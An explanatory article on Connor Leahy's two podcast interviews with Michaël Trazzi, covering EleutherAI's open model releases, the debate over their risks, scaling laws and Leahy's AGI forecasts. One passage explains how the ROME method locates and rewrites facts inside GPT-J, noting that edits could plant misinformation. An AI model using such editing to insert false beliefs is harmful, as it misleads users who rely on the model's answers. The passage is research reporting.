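# Connor Leahy's interviews on The Inside View: EleutherAI, scaling and short AGI timelines

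## The two interviews and their background

Connor Leahy is an artificial intelligence researcher and a co-founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that began building large language models in 2020 and gave them away. He also co-founded Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Michaël Trazzi interviewed him at length on two episodes of the podcast *The Inside View*, published on 4 May 2021 and 22 July 2022. Between the two episodes, Leahy went from open-source volunteer to chief executive of Conjecture, and about a third of the second interview is about the new company.

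Trazzi was running an AI safety meetup in Paris by January 2019 and posts on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The podcast's name comes from forecasting, where, as Trazzi explains in *About*, an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the problem at hand, while an outside view is based on how similar cases turned out. Trazzi wanted a place where people would lay out their inside views on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. So guests mostly explain how they think the technology works and what they expect to follow from that.

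Leahy had a day job at Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, when the podcast started. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038* (2021), ten weeks after the first interview, he described himself as one of the company's first hires and likened it to a European OpenAI with more openly commercial aims. He has since moved towards politics. A machine-written profile printed with the transcript of that show lists him as US director of ControlAI, a group that wants governments to ban artificial superintelligence, as of April 2026.

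### Language models, parameters and GPT-3

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. It works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". To write a paragraph, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the prediction again on the longer text.

The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine those predictions, and they start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in some real text, a formula measures how little probability it gave to the right answer, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the parameters encode a great deal of grammar, fact and style. Because nobody writes these numbers by hand, nobody can simply read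 them to learn what the finished model will do. Leahy, talking to Rutt, called such a system a "big black box of a bunch of numbers".

GPT-3 set all of this going. OpenAI released the paper describing the model in late May 2020 and opened commercial access some weeks later, when the venture capital firm a16z made a podcast episode explaining the excitement about what it called a text predictor. The full model has 175 billion parameters, and Microsoft held an exclusive licence to it, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. Other customers could send text to OpenAI's servers and get a continuation back, but they had no access to the parameters, which would have let them run the model privately, retrain it for another purpose, or study its internals. EleutherAI set out to make that possible for everyone, and whether it should have done so became the main dispute about Leahy's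 early career.

### From GPT-2 to Conjecture

Leahy first tried to reproduce an OpenAI model before EleutherAI existed. The model was GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced it in 2019 but held back the full version for some months for fear of misuse. According to Trazzi, the attempt took about two weeks, and Leahy had little experience of deep learning at the time. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that was among the first groups to worry about AI risk, then persuaded him not to release the result. Trazzi concedes that the copy did much worse than the original on many measures, and an OpenAI employee who had met Leahy in those days mainly remembered that nobody had benchmarked it carefully.

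EleutherAI started in 2020 as a joke among bored enthusiasts on the chat service Discord. According to the Open Source Initiative, Leahy was not serious when he suggested giving OpenAI "a run for their money". By the following summer, he was describing the group more soberly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he calls it a decentralised collective of machine learning engineers interested in scaling up large models and in alignment.

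The models came out over the next two years. The last column of the table gives the memory needed just to hold the parameters, assuming two bytes per parameter, a common size.

| Released | Model | Maker | Parameters | Size relative to GPT-3 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 1/117 | 3 GB |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 1 | 350 GB |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | up to 2.7 billion | 1/65 | 5 GB |
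| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | 1/29 | 12 GB |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | 1/9 | 40 GB |

In his introduction to the 2022 episode of *The Inside View*, Trazzi credits EleutherAI with having "open-sourced GPT-3 size models such as GPT-NeoX and GPT-J". This is misleading, because both models are far smaller than the GPT-3 that people usually mean. By the second interview, EleutherAI had published nothing larger than GPT-NeoX-20B.

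On a charitable reading, GPT-J did match a GPT-3 model, though not the best-known one. OpenAI sold GPT-3 in several sizes, and Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that GPT-J was roughly level on benchmarks with Curie, the second largest. He thought it was better at code and medical text and perhaps slightly worse at storytelling. This was partly because GPT-J was trained for longer, on 400 billion tokens rather than 300 billion, and partly because it had a more modern design. EleutherAI made the comparison itself. Leahy gave nearly all the credit for the model to one member, Ben Wang, who had help from Aran Komatsuzaki.

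When the first interview appeared in May 2021, GPT-Neo was the only model in the series that EleutherAI had released. GPT-J followed in June and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Trazzi's later introduction mentions both models alongside "the last episode", so a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that the two men had discussed them as finished work.

Leahy next founded Conjecture with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* dates his public announcement of the company to 8 April 2022. Alfour had earlier founded a cryptocurrency consultancy in France. According to a biography in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*, he met Leahy through EleutherAI after becoming alarmed by GPT-3. Leahy told Trazzi that the idea for Conjecture had been around since EleutherAI's early days and became concrete in about September or October 2021. The second interview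 came out fifteen weeks after the company's announcement.

### The 2021 interview

The first interview, "2. Connor Leahy on GPT3, EleutherAI and AI Alignment", lasts 88 minutes and 46 seconds. It is numbered 2, although Trazzi later said Leahy was the podcast's first guest. Number 1 in The Inside View's episode list is a 25-minute piece from 25 April 2021 called "Does the world really need another podcast?". Its title names no guest, so Trazzi presumably recorded it alone.

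Trazzi's description divides the episode into two chats. The first began with practical matters, such as how to speed up GPT-3's training and how other groups' recent announcements of large language models had changed Leahy's mind. It then turned to the claim that GPT-3 already counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) under some definitions. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work people can, and GPT-3 clearly fell short of that standard, so the claim depends on the definition.

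Trazzi supports the point with a link to 1:19:45 in an earlier video. Alan D. Thompson's *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* includes a chapter list with a section that starts seven seconds after that mark, on whether GPT-3 is intelligent and whether humans even are. The list is probably for the same video, in which case Leahy had been making the argument for some time before Trazzi interviewed him.

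The next two topics were the difficulty of adding planning to "GPT-N", shorthand for GPT-3's successors, and whether the brain does something like backpropagation. A language model continues a text; it has no separate part that sets a goal, compares possible courses of action and chooses among them, and adding one is not straightforward. Backpropagation is the method used in training to work out how much each parameter contributed to an error, starting from the output and moving back through the network. Neuroscientists have long doubted that real neurons could pass such signals backwards. Trazzi describes Leahy as explaining why the brain might approximate the method anyway. If it does, artificial networks and brains are more alike than they appear.

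The first chat ended with a more abstract discussion of Solomonoff priors and Pascal's mugging. A Solomonoff prior is an idealised rule for how much to believe a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It represents each hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a starting weight of about 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest such program, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Pascal's mugging is a trap for anyone who reasons this way and also maximises expected value. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to harm N people by some fantastic means. Because a short program can specify a number far larger than 2^L, the expected harm, N × 2^−L, is enormous however small the probability, and the reasoner hands over the money. Trazzi classes this as an adversarial attack, meaning an input designed to make a system go wrong.

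They also discussed whether direct work on alignment was tractable at all in 2021. The second chat covered Leahy's projects at EleutherAI at the time and multipolar scenarios, in which several AI developers or systems of comparable power compete and none dominates. It then returned to whether alignment work was tractable and ended with reasons to do technical alignment research. Alignment was therefore already a main subject of the first interview, so a sudden conversion after it cannot explain Conjecture.

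### The 2022 interview

The second conversation, "Connor Leahy–EleutherAI, Conjecture", lasts 177 minutes and 19 seconds, twice as long as the first. It opens with a minute of highlights, followed by eight chapters. Trazzi's time stamps give the approximate length of each chapter.

| Starts at | Chapter | Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:01:08 | AGI Meme Review | 12 | Joke charts that sort people by their attitude to AGI |
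| 0:13:36 | Current AI Progress | 12 | Leahy's reading of recent results |
| 0:25:43 | Defining AGI | 9 | What the term should mean |
| 0:34:36 | AGI Timelines | 21 | When AGI might arrive |
| 0:55:34 | Death with Dignity | 27 | An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 1:23:00 | EleutherAI | 23 | The collective's history and its critics |
| 1:46:09 | Conjecture | 58 | The new company |
| 2:43:58 | Twitter Q&A | 13 | Listeners' questions |

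The charts, which were circulating on Twitter that spring and summer, borrow the format of the political compass, with opinions about AGI along the axes. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and the best-known pessimist in the field, had published "Death with Dignity" in April 2022. He argues in it that humanity will probably fail to solve alignment in time, and that people should work to improve the odds anyway, without fooling themselves or resorting to desperate schemes. Leahy largely agreed with the essay and talked about it for longer than he talked about EleutherAI.

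Leahy does not seem to have come back for a third interview. No later title in The Inside View's episode list names him. The list ends on 23 August 2024, and the feed had nothing newer in mid-2026. His discussions still came up in later episodes. In September 2022, the forecaster Alex Lawsen came on to explain, among other things, why one cannot "update all the way bro", an idea that Trazzi and Leahy had discussed. A year later, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach spent part of a nearly three-hour episode answering points that Leahy had made against him in a debate elsewhere. Trazzi also interviewed two of Leahy's EleutherAI colleagues, Komatsuzaki and Curtis Huebner, in episodes released in July 2023.

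### What survives of each conversation

The 2022 interview is the better documented of the two, with audio, video and a full transcript, which Trazzi divided into 74 short sections. On the day of release, Trazzi also posted a long selection of quotations to LessWrong, whose index lists 29 comments on the post. The same index lists a listener's notes from 15 September 2022. These are useful but need care, since the note-taker chose only what seemed interesting and did not aim for precision. The notes are also written in the first person as Leahy, though the words may not be his. A separate podcast reissued audio from the interview's video as *[AI] The origin of EleutherAI*.

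The 2021 interview is available as audio, with a one-paragraph description by Trazzi that links to neither a video nor a transcript. The description is reliable on the topics discussed but gives little indication of what Leahy argued about them, apart from a couple of phrases that show which side he took.

Other interviews fill some of the gap. Leahy appeared on The Jim Rutt Show in June and July 2021, and both episodes have transcripts. He also appeared on The Gradient Podcast, in *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment*, on 3 February 2022, two months before he announced Conjecture. The Rutt interviews are close enough in time to be decent evidence of what he believed that spring, but they don't show what he said to Trazzi.

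## Whether EleutherAI was right to publish large language models

By the 2022 interview, Leahy most wanted to answer critics in his own field, AI alignment. Many people who work on alignment worry that helping others build powerful AI leaves less time to make it safe, and EleutherAI had been releasing language models for free since March 2021. Leahy shared this worry, but argued that these models added very little harm and that making them public did a fair amount of good.

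Trazzi's description of the 2021 interview omits Leahy's reasons for publishing, so the earlier version of the argument comes mainly from an EleutherAI blog post and Leahy's conversations with Jim Rutt that summer.

### Whether the harm was already done

Leahy told Trazzi that 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened the moment OpenAI published its paper. He compared it to the nuclear bomb, where "the only secret was that it was possible". The paper showed that a known design kept getting better when made about a hundred times larger. After that, any company with enough money could buy the chips and do the same. Leahy also thought that researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood this very quickly, and that only the alignment community had missed it. If so, EleutherAI could hardly have alerted those labs by publishing its models.

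EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* had already made this argument, with the same figure and the same line about the secret. It adds that OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best over anyone copying its work, and lists six other large models, several of them Asian. It also assumes that the most dangerous 1% of users would cause more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them.

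The 99% figure is a guess, and Leahy's earlier account complicates it. In June 2021, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Connor Leahy on Deep Learning*, he said that most people had considered scaling a joke before GPT-3, and that the most dangerous thing OpenAI did was to tell the world that scaling worked. This is compatible with his 2022 claim if the big labs changed their minds soon after the paper. But if one demonstration could change that many minds, a second one by unpaid volunteers might have changed others.

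EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. But these volunteers were unusually lucky. Google gave them time on its own chips, and a cloud company called CoreWeave offered them graphics processors. Leahy put the value of this support in the millions. Even so, their largest model by mid-2022 was a ninth the size of GPT-3. The argument is therefore stronger for rich companies, which didn't need EleutherAI's help, than for everyone else.

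In 2021, some people also feared that language models would flood public debate with fake text. EleutherAI replied that troll farms could already do this cheaply, and that restricting access would hide society's weakness without fixing it. It called the models a "Photoshop for text". Trazzi's selected quotations from the second interview don't include this argument. It is a reasonable answer to worries about disinformation, but it does little to address worries about AI takeover.

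### What researchers did with the models

The case for publishing is mostly that it gives researchers access to large models. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said that such models would become a commodity whatever EleutherAI did, and that EleutherAI's biggest influence would be letting academics study them. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said his research was stuck because the behaviour he wanted to study did not show up clearly in smaller models.

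He gave Rutt an example of work that requires access to a model's parameters. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. With that access, a researcher can calculate which numbers would make the model do best at some task, including lists that fall between those for real words. OpenAI's customers could not do this with GPT-3. The example also shows why critics were uneasy, since the technique improves models' performance and has no special connection to safety.

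Some alignment researchers had told Leahy to make do with GPT-2, or at least to name three experiments that required something bigger. He thought this missed the point, because people learn things from building and studying a large model that they would not learn from papers. As evidence that others had benefited too, he mentioned that Redwood, an alignment research group, used GPT-Neo models, and he praised a paper from David Bau's laboratory that used GPT-J.

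He got the title slightly wrong, but the paper is evidently the one by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where a model keeps a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on the sentence three times:

1. They ran it normally and recorded all the intermediate results inside the network.
2. They scrambled the numbers that stood for "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
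3. They scrambled them again but put back one of the original intermediate results.

If "Seattle" became much more likely in the third run than in the second, the restored piece carried the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the strongest effects inside the sentence came from the network's middle layers as the model processed the last token of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts there. Their method, ROME, treats a layer's table of parameters as a store in which a "key" (the Space Needle) retrieves a "value" (the information stored about it). ROME computes a new value that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the table so that the old key retrieves the new value, disturbing everything else as little as possible.

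The team tested the method on GPT-J with 2,000 false facts. After the edit, GPT-J rated the new fact as more likely than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the team rephrased the question. For similar subjects, it still rated the right answer as more likely in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the new fact also changed GPT-J's answers, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 10.3%.

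Nobody could have done this through OpenAI's paid service. But the main tracing experiments used GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, and GPT-J was used to show that the editing also worked on a model four times the size. So for this paper at least, the people who told Leahy to use GPT-2 were mostly right.

A later study makes a better example for him. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the tracing method on 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that it doesn't show where to edit. At the layer ROME normally edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful where tracing found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Because GPT-J was public, a second team could test a prominent claim about the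 insides of language models on the same model. Most of that team had Google affiliations, which suggests that a shared model was useful even to people at a large company.

It is harder to say how much any of this contributes to safety. Hase and colleagues concluded that understanding a model better may not always help people change its behaviour, and Meng and colleagues warned that people could edit models directly to plant misinformation.

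### Experience and recruits

Leahy made two more points in 2022 that are largely absent from the 2021 blog post. One was that most of his knowledge, and his competitive advantage, came from building models, and that this had been very useful in setting up Conjecture. That may well be true, but it is a reason to build models, not to publish them. The best reply is that a volunteer group would probably have struggled to attract good engineers without promising an open release.

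His other point was that EleutherAI helped make alignment a serious subject among machine learning researchers, who tended to see it as a strange interest of some people in Berkeley. EleutherAI took alignment seriously, and it had credibility because its members built real models. Leahy said that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, and four of them went into alignment. He also said he knew several professors who came because they were interested in scaling and were persuaded that alignment mattered.

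The sample is tiny, and it leaves out the many people who passed through the chat server and may have taken what they learned to ordinary AI companies. Leahy and Sid Black, two of EleutherAI's three founders, went to Conjecture, a company they had started themselves, so anyone who doubts Conjecture's value will give the four less weight. *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI*, a retrospective on LessWrong, also gives a more modest account of the early days. Many core members thought alignment was important, but it was not the main focus, and they mostly discussed it in a chat channel while working on other things. The group added reading groups and more channels as it grew.

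### The case-by-case policy and the two secrets

EleutherAI never promised to publish everything. In its 2021 post, it said it would not release an unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do. Leahy repeated the example to Trazzi and insisted that each release had needed its own justification.

The GPT-2 episode partly shaped the policy. Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that he had come to respect OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2, which was that the model was probably harmless but some later model would not be, and the field needed to practise being careful before then. He admitted that he had been "the dick in that situation". The same reasoning could have counted against releasing GPT-J. By 2021, though, he no longer trusted OpenAI, which he thought had become far too commercial.

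To show that EleutherAI could keep a secret, Leahy told Trazzi that it had been the first to discover at least two ways to make models more capable, and had kept both quiet. He named only one, chain-of-thought prompting, which can greatly improve a model's answers by getting it to write out intermediate steps first. He said EleutherAI later published the idea, and he believed he had shown Yudkowsky a draft beforehand.

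Some circumstantial evidence supports this. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) found that a well-worded request to GPT-3 could do better than one with worked examples. Both also co-wrote *GPT-NeoX-20B* with Black, Biderman and others, EleutherAI's paper on its largest model, and *Prompt Programming* may be the publication Leahy had in mind. He also told Rutt that two friends had written a paper on how GPT-3 translates better if the prompt mentions a "masterful French translator", which sounds like the same work. *Prompt Programming* came out in February 2021, almost a year before the Google paper that made chain-of-thought prompting famous. None of this confirms that EleutherAI was first or that it held the idea back, and Yudkowsky does not seem to have commented. One LessWrong user instead credits a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure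 game, though another user doubts it. The second secret remains unidentified.

If the story is true, it raises a problem for the policy. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the technique became public 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so many people were already using a model that was much more capable than they had thought. He suggests that it may be impossible to reliably measure a model's abilities before releasing it. EleutherAI had argued that models of GPT-3's size were safe to publish because GPT-3 existed and nothing terrible had happened. Its members then apparently found a hidden ability in that kind of model and went on publishing. If such an ability proved harmful, a company that sells access could withdraw its model, but EleutherAI could not recall the copies it had released.

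The policy was also stricter about models than about the data and techniques used to build them. EleutherAI published the Pile, its 800-gigabyte collection of training text, without restrictions. Leahy told Rutt that it should be enough to train a model with one to ten trillion parameters, up to two orders of magnitude more than the largest of the time. EleutherAI also published a blog post introducing Western researchers to a Chinese technique for representing word order, which its members had found to work better. The Pile and the blog post probably helped people at the frontier more than GPT-J did.

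Leahy told Trazzi that he didn't think releasing GPT-J was a mistake, but that it may have been, and that people who disagreed with him were not being unreasonable.

### The objections on LessWrong

The thread under Trazzi's post of quotations turned into an argument about Leahy's judgement. It began when a user called lc wrote that everything Leahy had done so far was compatible with a search for status. In lc's account, an ambitious man with a talent for machine learning would keep finding reasons why the work that made him famous was also good for the world. Other commenters found this toxic, and lc retracted the comment. Lc still thought the charge might be literally true, but regretted making it against someone who was "basically doing something good". Lc also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, needed the lecture far more.

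A user called Ofer thought the discussion was worth having and shifted its focus from people's motives to their circumstances. Ofer was concerned about people in the alignment community who spread AI capabilities or start for-profit AI companies on their own initiative, particularly when they have a serious conflict of interest. The concern about acting alone applies strongly to open models. If ten groups could each publish a model and nine think it too dangerous, the tenth can still publish it, and nobody can take it back. As for conflicts of interest, Nat Friedman, then head of GitHub, noticed Leahy because of EleutherAI's success and asked whether he had thought of starting a company.

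Trazzi defended Leahy by describing how the project had looked to the people involved. Nobody had expected a joke on a chat server to attract thousands of people. Once it had, Leahy could hardly delete the server or tell people who had worked for months that they should not publish. Ofer replied that Trazzi had eloquently described a general pattern that could contribute to human extinction. This seems right. Trazzi's account is a good reason to forgive Leahy, but a project that nobody feels able to stop is exactly what the critics feared, and the next one may involve a more dangerous model.

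The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, had also been unconvinced. It turned down Leahy's application on behalf of EleutherAI because the group's work looked mostly like capabilities research, a grantmaker there later recalled. The fund told Leahy it would be interested in paying for alignment research instead.

### Trazzi's attempt to put numbers on it

In the same thread, Trazzi tried to estimate EleutherAI's overall effect on the chances of aligning AI. His unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 meant equal harm and +1 meant enough good to cancel it. He considered eight effects and gave each a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value.

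| Effect | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting more researchers in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Possible harm from future open models | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interesting machine learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment, some to found Conjecture | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in present-day models | 0.1 | 0.5 |
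| Creating a place where both groups talk and alignment has status | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi added up each column, called the result an 80% range of (−1, 3.275), and concluded that EleutherAI was plausibly good on balance. He knew that probabilities don't add up this way. The total would fall to −1 if, for instance, all eight effects were at their low ends. Each has a 10% chance of being that low or lower, so if they are independent, the chance that all eight are is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. Adding the ends gives a true 80% range only if the eight effects always rise and fall together.

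If the terms in Trazzi's sum are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the midpoint of the total is still 1.14. The distance from that midpoint to either end of the range is the square root of the sum of the squared distances for each term. This is √0.708, or about 0.84, so the range is about (0.3, 2.0). The corrected sum is more favourable to EleutherAI than Trazzi's own, with about a 4% chance that EleutherAI did net harm.

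This result is only slightly reassuring, because the inputs are guesses. Trazzi made them after talking for hours with Leahy and with someone who had worked on GPT-J, and none came from a critic. He also seems to have counted some of the same benefit twice, since much of the purpose of a place where alignment has status is to get engineers interested in alignment. Without the last row, the range becomes about (−0.2, 1.4), and the verdict is no longer clear.

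The scaling row is also doubtful. Trazzi thought EleutherAI did far more to interest people in alignment than in scaling, because GPT-3 had already provided evidence for scaling. But EleutherAI started out building large models, with alignment as a side topic.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Leahy's main argument. If 99% of the damage came from the GPT-3 paper, everything that followed should add up to about 0.01 units. Trazzi's three purely negative rows total between 0.2 and 1.5, at least twenty times more, though he was a sympathetic interviewer and had just heard the argument at length. The two men were not measuring quite the same thing, since Trazzi included the Pile and models that did not exist yet.

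### Leahy's later view of open models

By 2022, Leahy was distancing himself from open-source groups that had split off from EleutherAI or were loosely related to it. Some of them believed in openness as a principle, and he told Trazzi that what they were making was not a good idea. Conjecture did not publish its models by default. When people thought he had changed his mind, he wrote that this was not a deep shift, because EleutherAI under him had only ever favoured releasing some models in some situations, and never ones that pushed the frontier.

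Leahy did not disown EleutherAI. In 2023, according to *The View from 30,000 Feet*, he joined the board of the new non-profit that took over its work, which others ran.

By April 2026 Leahy's position was much stricter. According to the machine-written profile published with The Jim Rutt Show's *Connor Leahy on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he compared AI to weapons of mass destruction, wanted to make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, and wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it, as with nuclear reactors. The profile does not mention open models separately, but such a rule would stop a dangerous one before anyone could publish it. Although EleutherAI had called it futile in 2021 to keep GPT-3-like technology away from determined people, Leahy now thinks a worldwide ban on something far more powerful is worth campaigning for. The profile says he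 discussed ControlAI's estimate that $500 million would buy a 40% chance of getting one.

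## Scaling and the forecast of AGI within years

The harm EleutherAI could have done by helping others build language models depends partly on how far off AGI is. Leahy has thought since at least 2021 that it is probably years away rather than many decades. His argument starts from the discovery that language models improve predictably as they grow.

### What a scaling law measures

The error that training reduces is called the loss. For each token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 1/2, the loss is 0.69; if p was 1/10, it is 2.3. The average loss over a large amount of text the model wasn't trained on measures how well it predicts.

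A scaling law is a formula for how this average falls as the model gets larger. In the simplest form, the loss is (c/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show in June 2021 that most of the research came from OpenAI, in papers co-written by Jared Kaplan. The first of these, from 2020, put α at about 0.076. A model 100 times larger, with enough text to learn from, therefore has 100^−0.076, or about 70%, of the original loss. Each further hundredfold increase in size reduces the loss to about 70% of its previous value.

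According to Leahy, the pattern held across about four orders of magnitude, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could work out in advance how large a model to train and on how much text. At the time, the usual answer was to increase model size faster than the amount of text. In March 2022, before the second interview, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that labs had been training models on far too little text, and that model size and text should grow at about the same rate.

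Low loss also differs from skill, as Leahy himself said in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), a podcast episode released six months after his second interview with Trazzi. On many reasoning tasks, models score close to zero until they reach a certain size or amount of training, then improve abruptly. The smooth overall curve may be the sum of thousands of these jumps. No theory predicts where they fall, so nobody could have predicted that a model would learn some task at, in his example, 74.3 billion parameters. A scaling law alone therefore can't predict when AGI will arrive, and Leahy needed other reasons to think it was close.

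### Why Leahy thought little was missing

Leahy's first reason was GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and write stories even though it was little more than a much larger GPT-2. He told Rutt that his jaw dropped when he read the paper. A friend of his who was making a video game set in dreams needed names for the characters. With GPT-2, the friend had to supply a list of sample names and hope the model would continue it, but with GPT-3 it was usually enough to describe the game and ask.

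Leahy has given different accounts of when he changed his mind. In 2023 he said it happened around 2019, before GPT-3 existed. In April 2026, according to the machine-written profile published with The Jim Rutt Show's July 2021 episode, he called GPT-2 the "oh shit" moment. The accounts are consistent if GPT-2 alarmed him and GPT-3 removed most of his remaining doubts.

His second reason came from biology. Leahy thinks that a human brain is basically a larger chimpanzee brain, and that most of the remaining difference is culture. People pass on what they learn, so each generation can start where the last one stopped. An AI can absorb much of this from human text, and its size isn't limited by the width of a birth canal. He gave the example of early humans who made the same simple tools for about 70,000 years before art and new technology suddenly spread, with no visible change in their skeletons.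 He called this wild speculation, and many archaeologists think the change was gradual. Even if he is right about the Stone Age, that wouldn't be enough to show that a neural network can become generally intelligent in the same way.

Leahy did see obstacles in 2021. One was planning, which Trazzi lists among the first interview's topics without saying how serious Leahy thought it was. Another was memory, which Leahy discussed on The Jim Rutt Show that June. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and Leahy explained that the cost of training grows with the square of this window's length. Rutt wanted a window of a million tokens, 488 times as long, which by Leahy's rule would make training about 240,000 times as expensive. Leahy expected researchers to find a way round this soon, perhaps by giving models a scratch pad.

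A month later, he said on The Jim Rutt Show that for the first time in his career he could see a route to AGI with no step labelled "magic". He thought a model trained on text, images and video together would probably be enough for AI that transforms the economy, and that language alone had a better chance than most people believed.

By January 2023, Leahy thought AGI still required two to five insights, each about as hard to find as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. He thought researchers could find all of them within a year if they looked in the right places, though he didn't expect science to be that efficient. So he does not quite hold the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models will reach general intelligence without fundamentally new ideas.

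He would not say what the insights were because he thought that might help someone build AGI. This is reasonable if he is right about the danger, but it means others can't check the most important step in his argument. Someone who thought fifteen insights were missing would forecast a much later date from the same evidence.

### GPT-3 and the two definitions of AGI

The 2021 interview also covered the claim that GPT-3 is AGI under some definitions. Leahy gave one such definition on the Future of Life Institute podcast: a system that can learn any task to at least human level with reasonable computing power and effort. Much office work consists of turning one text into another, such as a complaint into a reply. Leahy argued that a large GPT model could learn most of these tasks from enough labelled examples. He admitted there were many it had not learned, and said he used this definition partly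 because it started great arguments.

The claim is weaker than it sounds, because "reasonable effort" has to include collecting a set of examples for each new task, and a new employee needs much less help than that. Leahy's complaint that people keep changing the standard for AGI was more convincing. He thought that if he had described GPT-3's abilities to researchers before it existed, most would have agreed to call it AGI.

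His stricter definition is AI that has whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack. He explained it with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. An AGI in this sense doesn't need to be good at predicting protein shapes itself, but when given the problem, it invents AlphaFold and uses it.

Leahy's January 2023 forecasts are for AGI under the stricter definition, since he was talking about the "strong version" when he gave them. Under the looser definition, AGI would already have existed.

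### The forecasts

In July 2021, Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that his timelines for AGI were "five to 15 years", which means 2026 to 2036. He attached no probabilities to the range. It was much shorter than the median expert forecast of 40 to 50 years in a poll Rutt recalled. Rutt himself leaned towards 30 or 40 years.

Conjecture was planning for AGI within five years, and Leahy said in the 2022 interview that "even if we just have 30% on it happening", this would be enough to act on. He meant the 30% as a probability high enough to justify the plan, not as his own forecast.

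He gave actual odds in January 2023:

- 1% that AGI already existed and nobody had noticed
- 30% that it would arrive within four or five years, so by January 2027 or January 2028
- 50% by 2030 or 2035
- 99% by 2100

Leahy called this the joke timeline he usually gave people, so he had probably been saying something similar in 2022. The timeline is also compatible with what he told Rutt, since the middle of the 2021 range is 2031. Nobody can measure how far his view moved between the two interviews with Trazzi, because he gave the range without probabilities.

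In 2023, Leahy gave "2030, or like 2035" as the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and those two dates would call for quite different plans. His 30% chance of AGI by January 2028 implies an average chance of about 7% in each year before then, assuming that it hasn't already arrived. After that, the yearly chance rises to about 11% if the total reaches 50% at the end of 2030, but falls to about 4% if it only gets there at the end of 2035.

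Gus Docker, the host, asked whether a 25% chance of AGI in five years meant betting against the stock market. Leahy compared himself to an assistant who finds the chief executive dead in the office. The share price is wrong until somebody who knows about the death trades on it. He also said that investors who believed him might sell AI companies instead of buying them, because those companies were "going to kill everybody". This second argument is good, because a market has trouble pricing an event after which nobody can collect. The comparison with the assistant is weaker. Leahy did have some private information, as he said he had seen GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months later. But a new model is less conclusive evidence than a body, because people who have seen the same model disagree about what it implies.

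Leahy's later statements are harder to evaluate. The April 2026 profile quotes him saying that AI already outperformed any junior lawyer at legal tasks and that massive unemployment was coming. He has also reportedly warned of a "point of no return" within 18 months, after which people will have lost the chance to stop the technology. AGI could arrive before or after that point.

### "Update all the way"

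Leahy said in 2023 that he had repeatedly expected advances to take a long time, only for them to happen soon afterwards. Around 2019, he decided to stop being surprised and update "all the way". He argued that if you can foresee that your forecast will keep moving in one direction, you should move it now.

The rule behind this is called conservation of expected evidence. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, but you are certain you will raise it to 30% after seeing next year's models. Then you should say 30% today.

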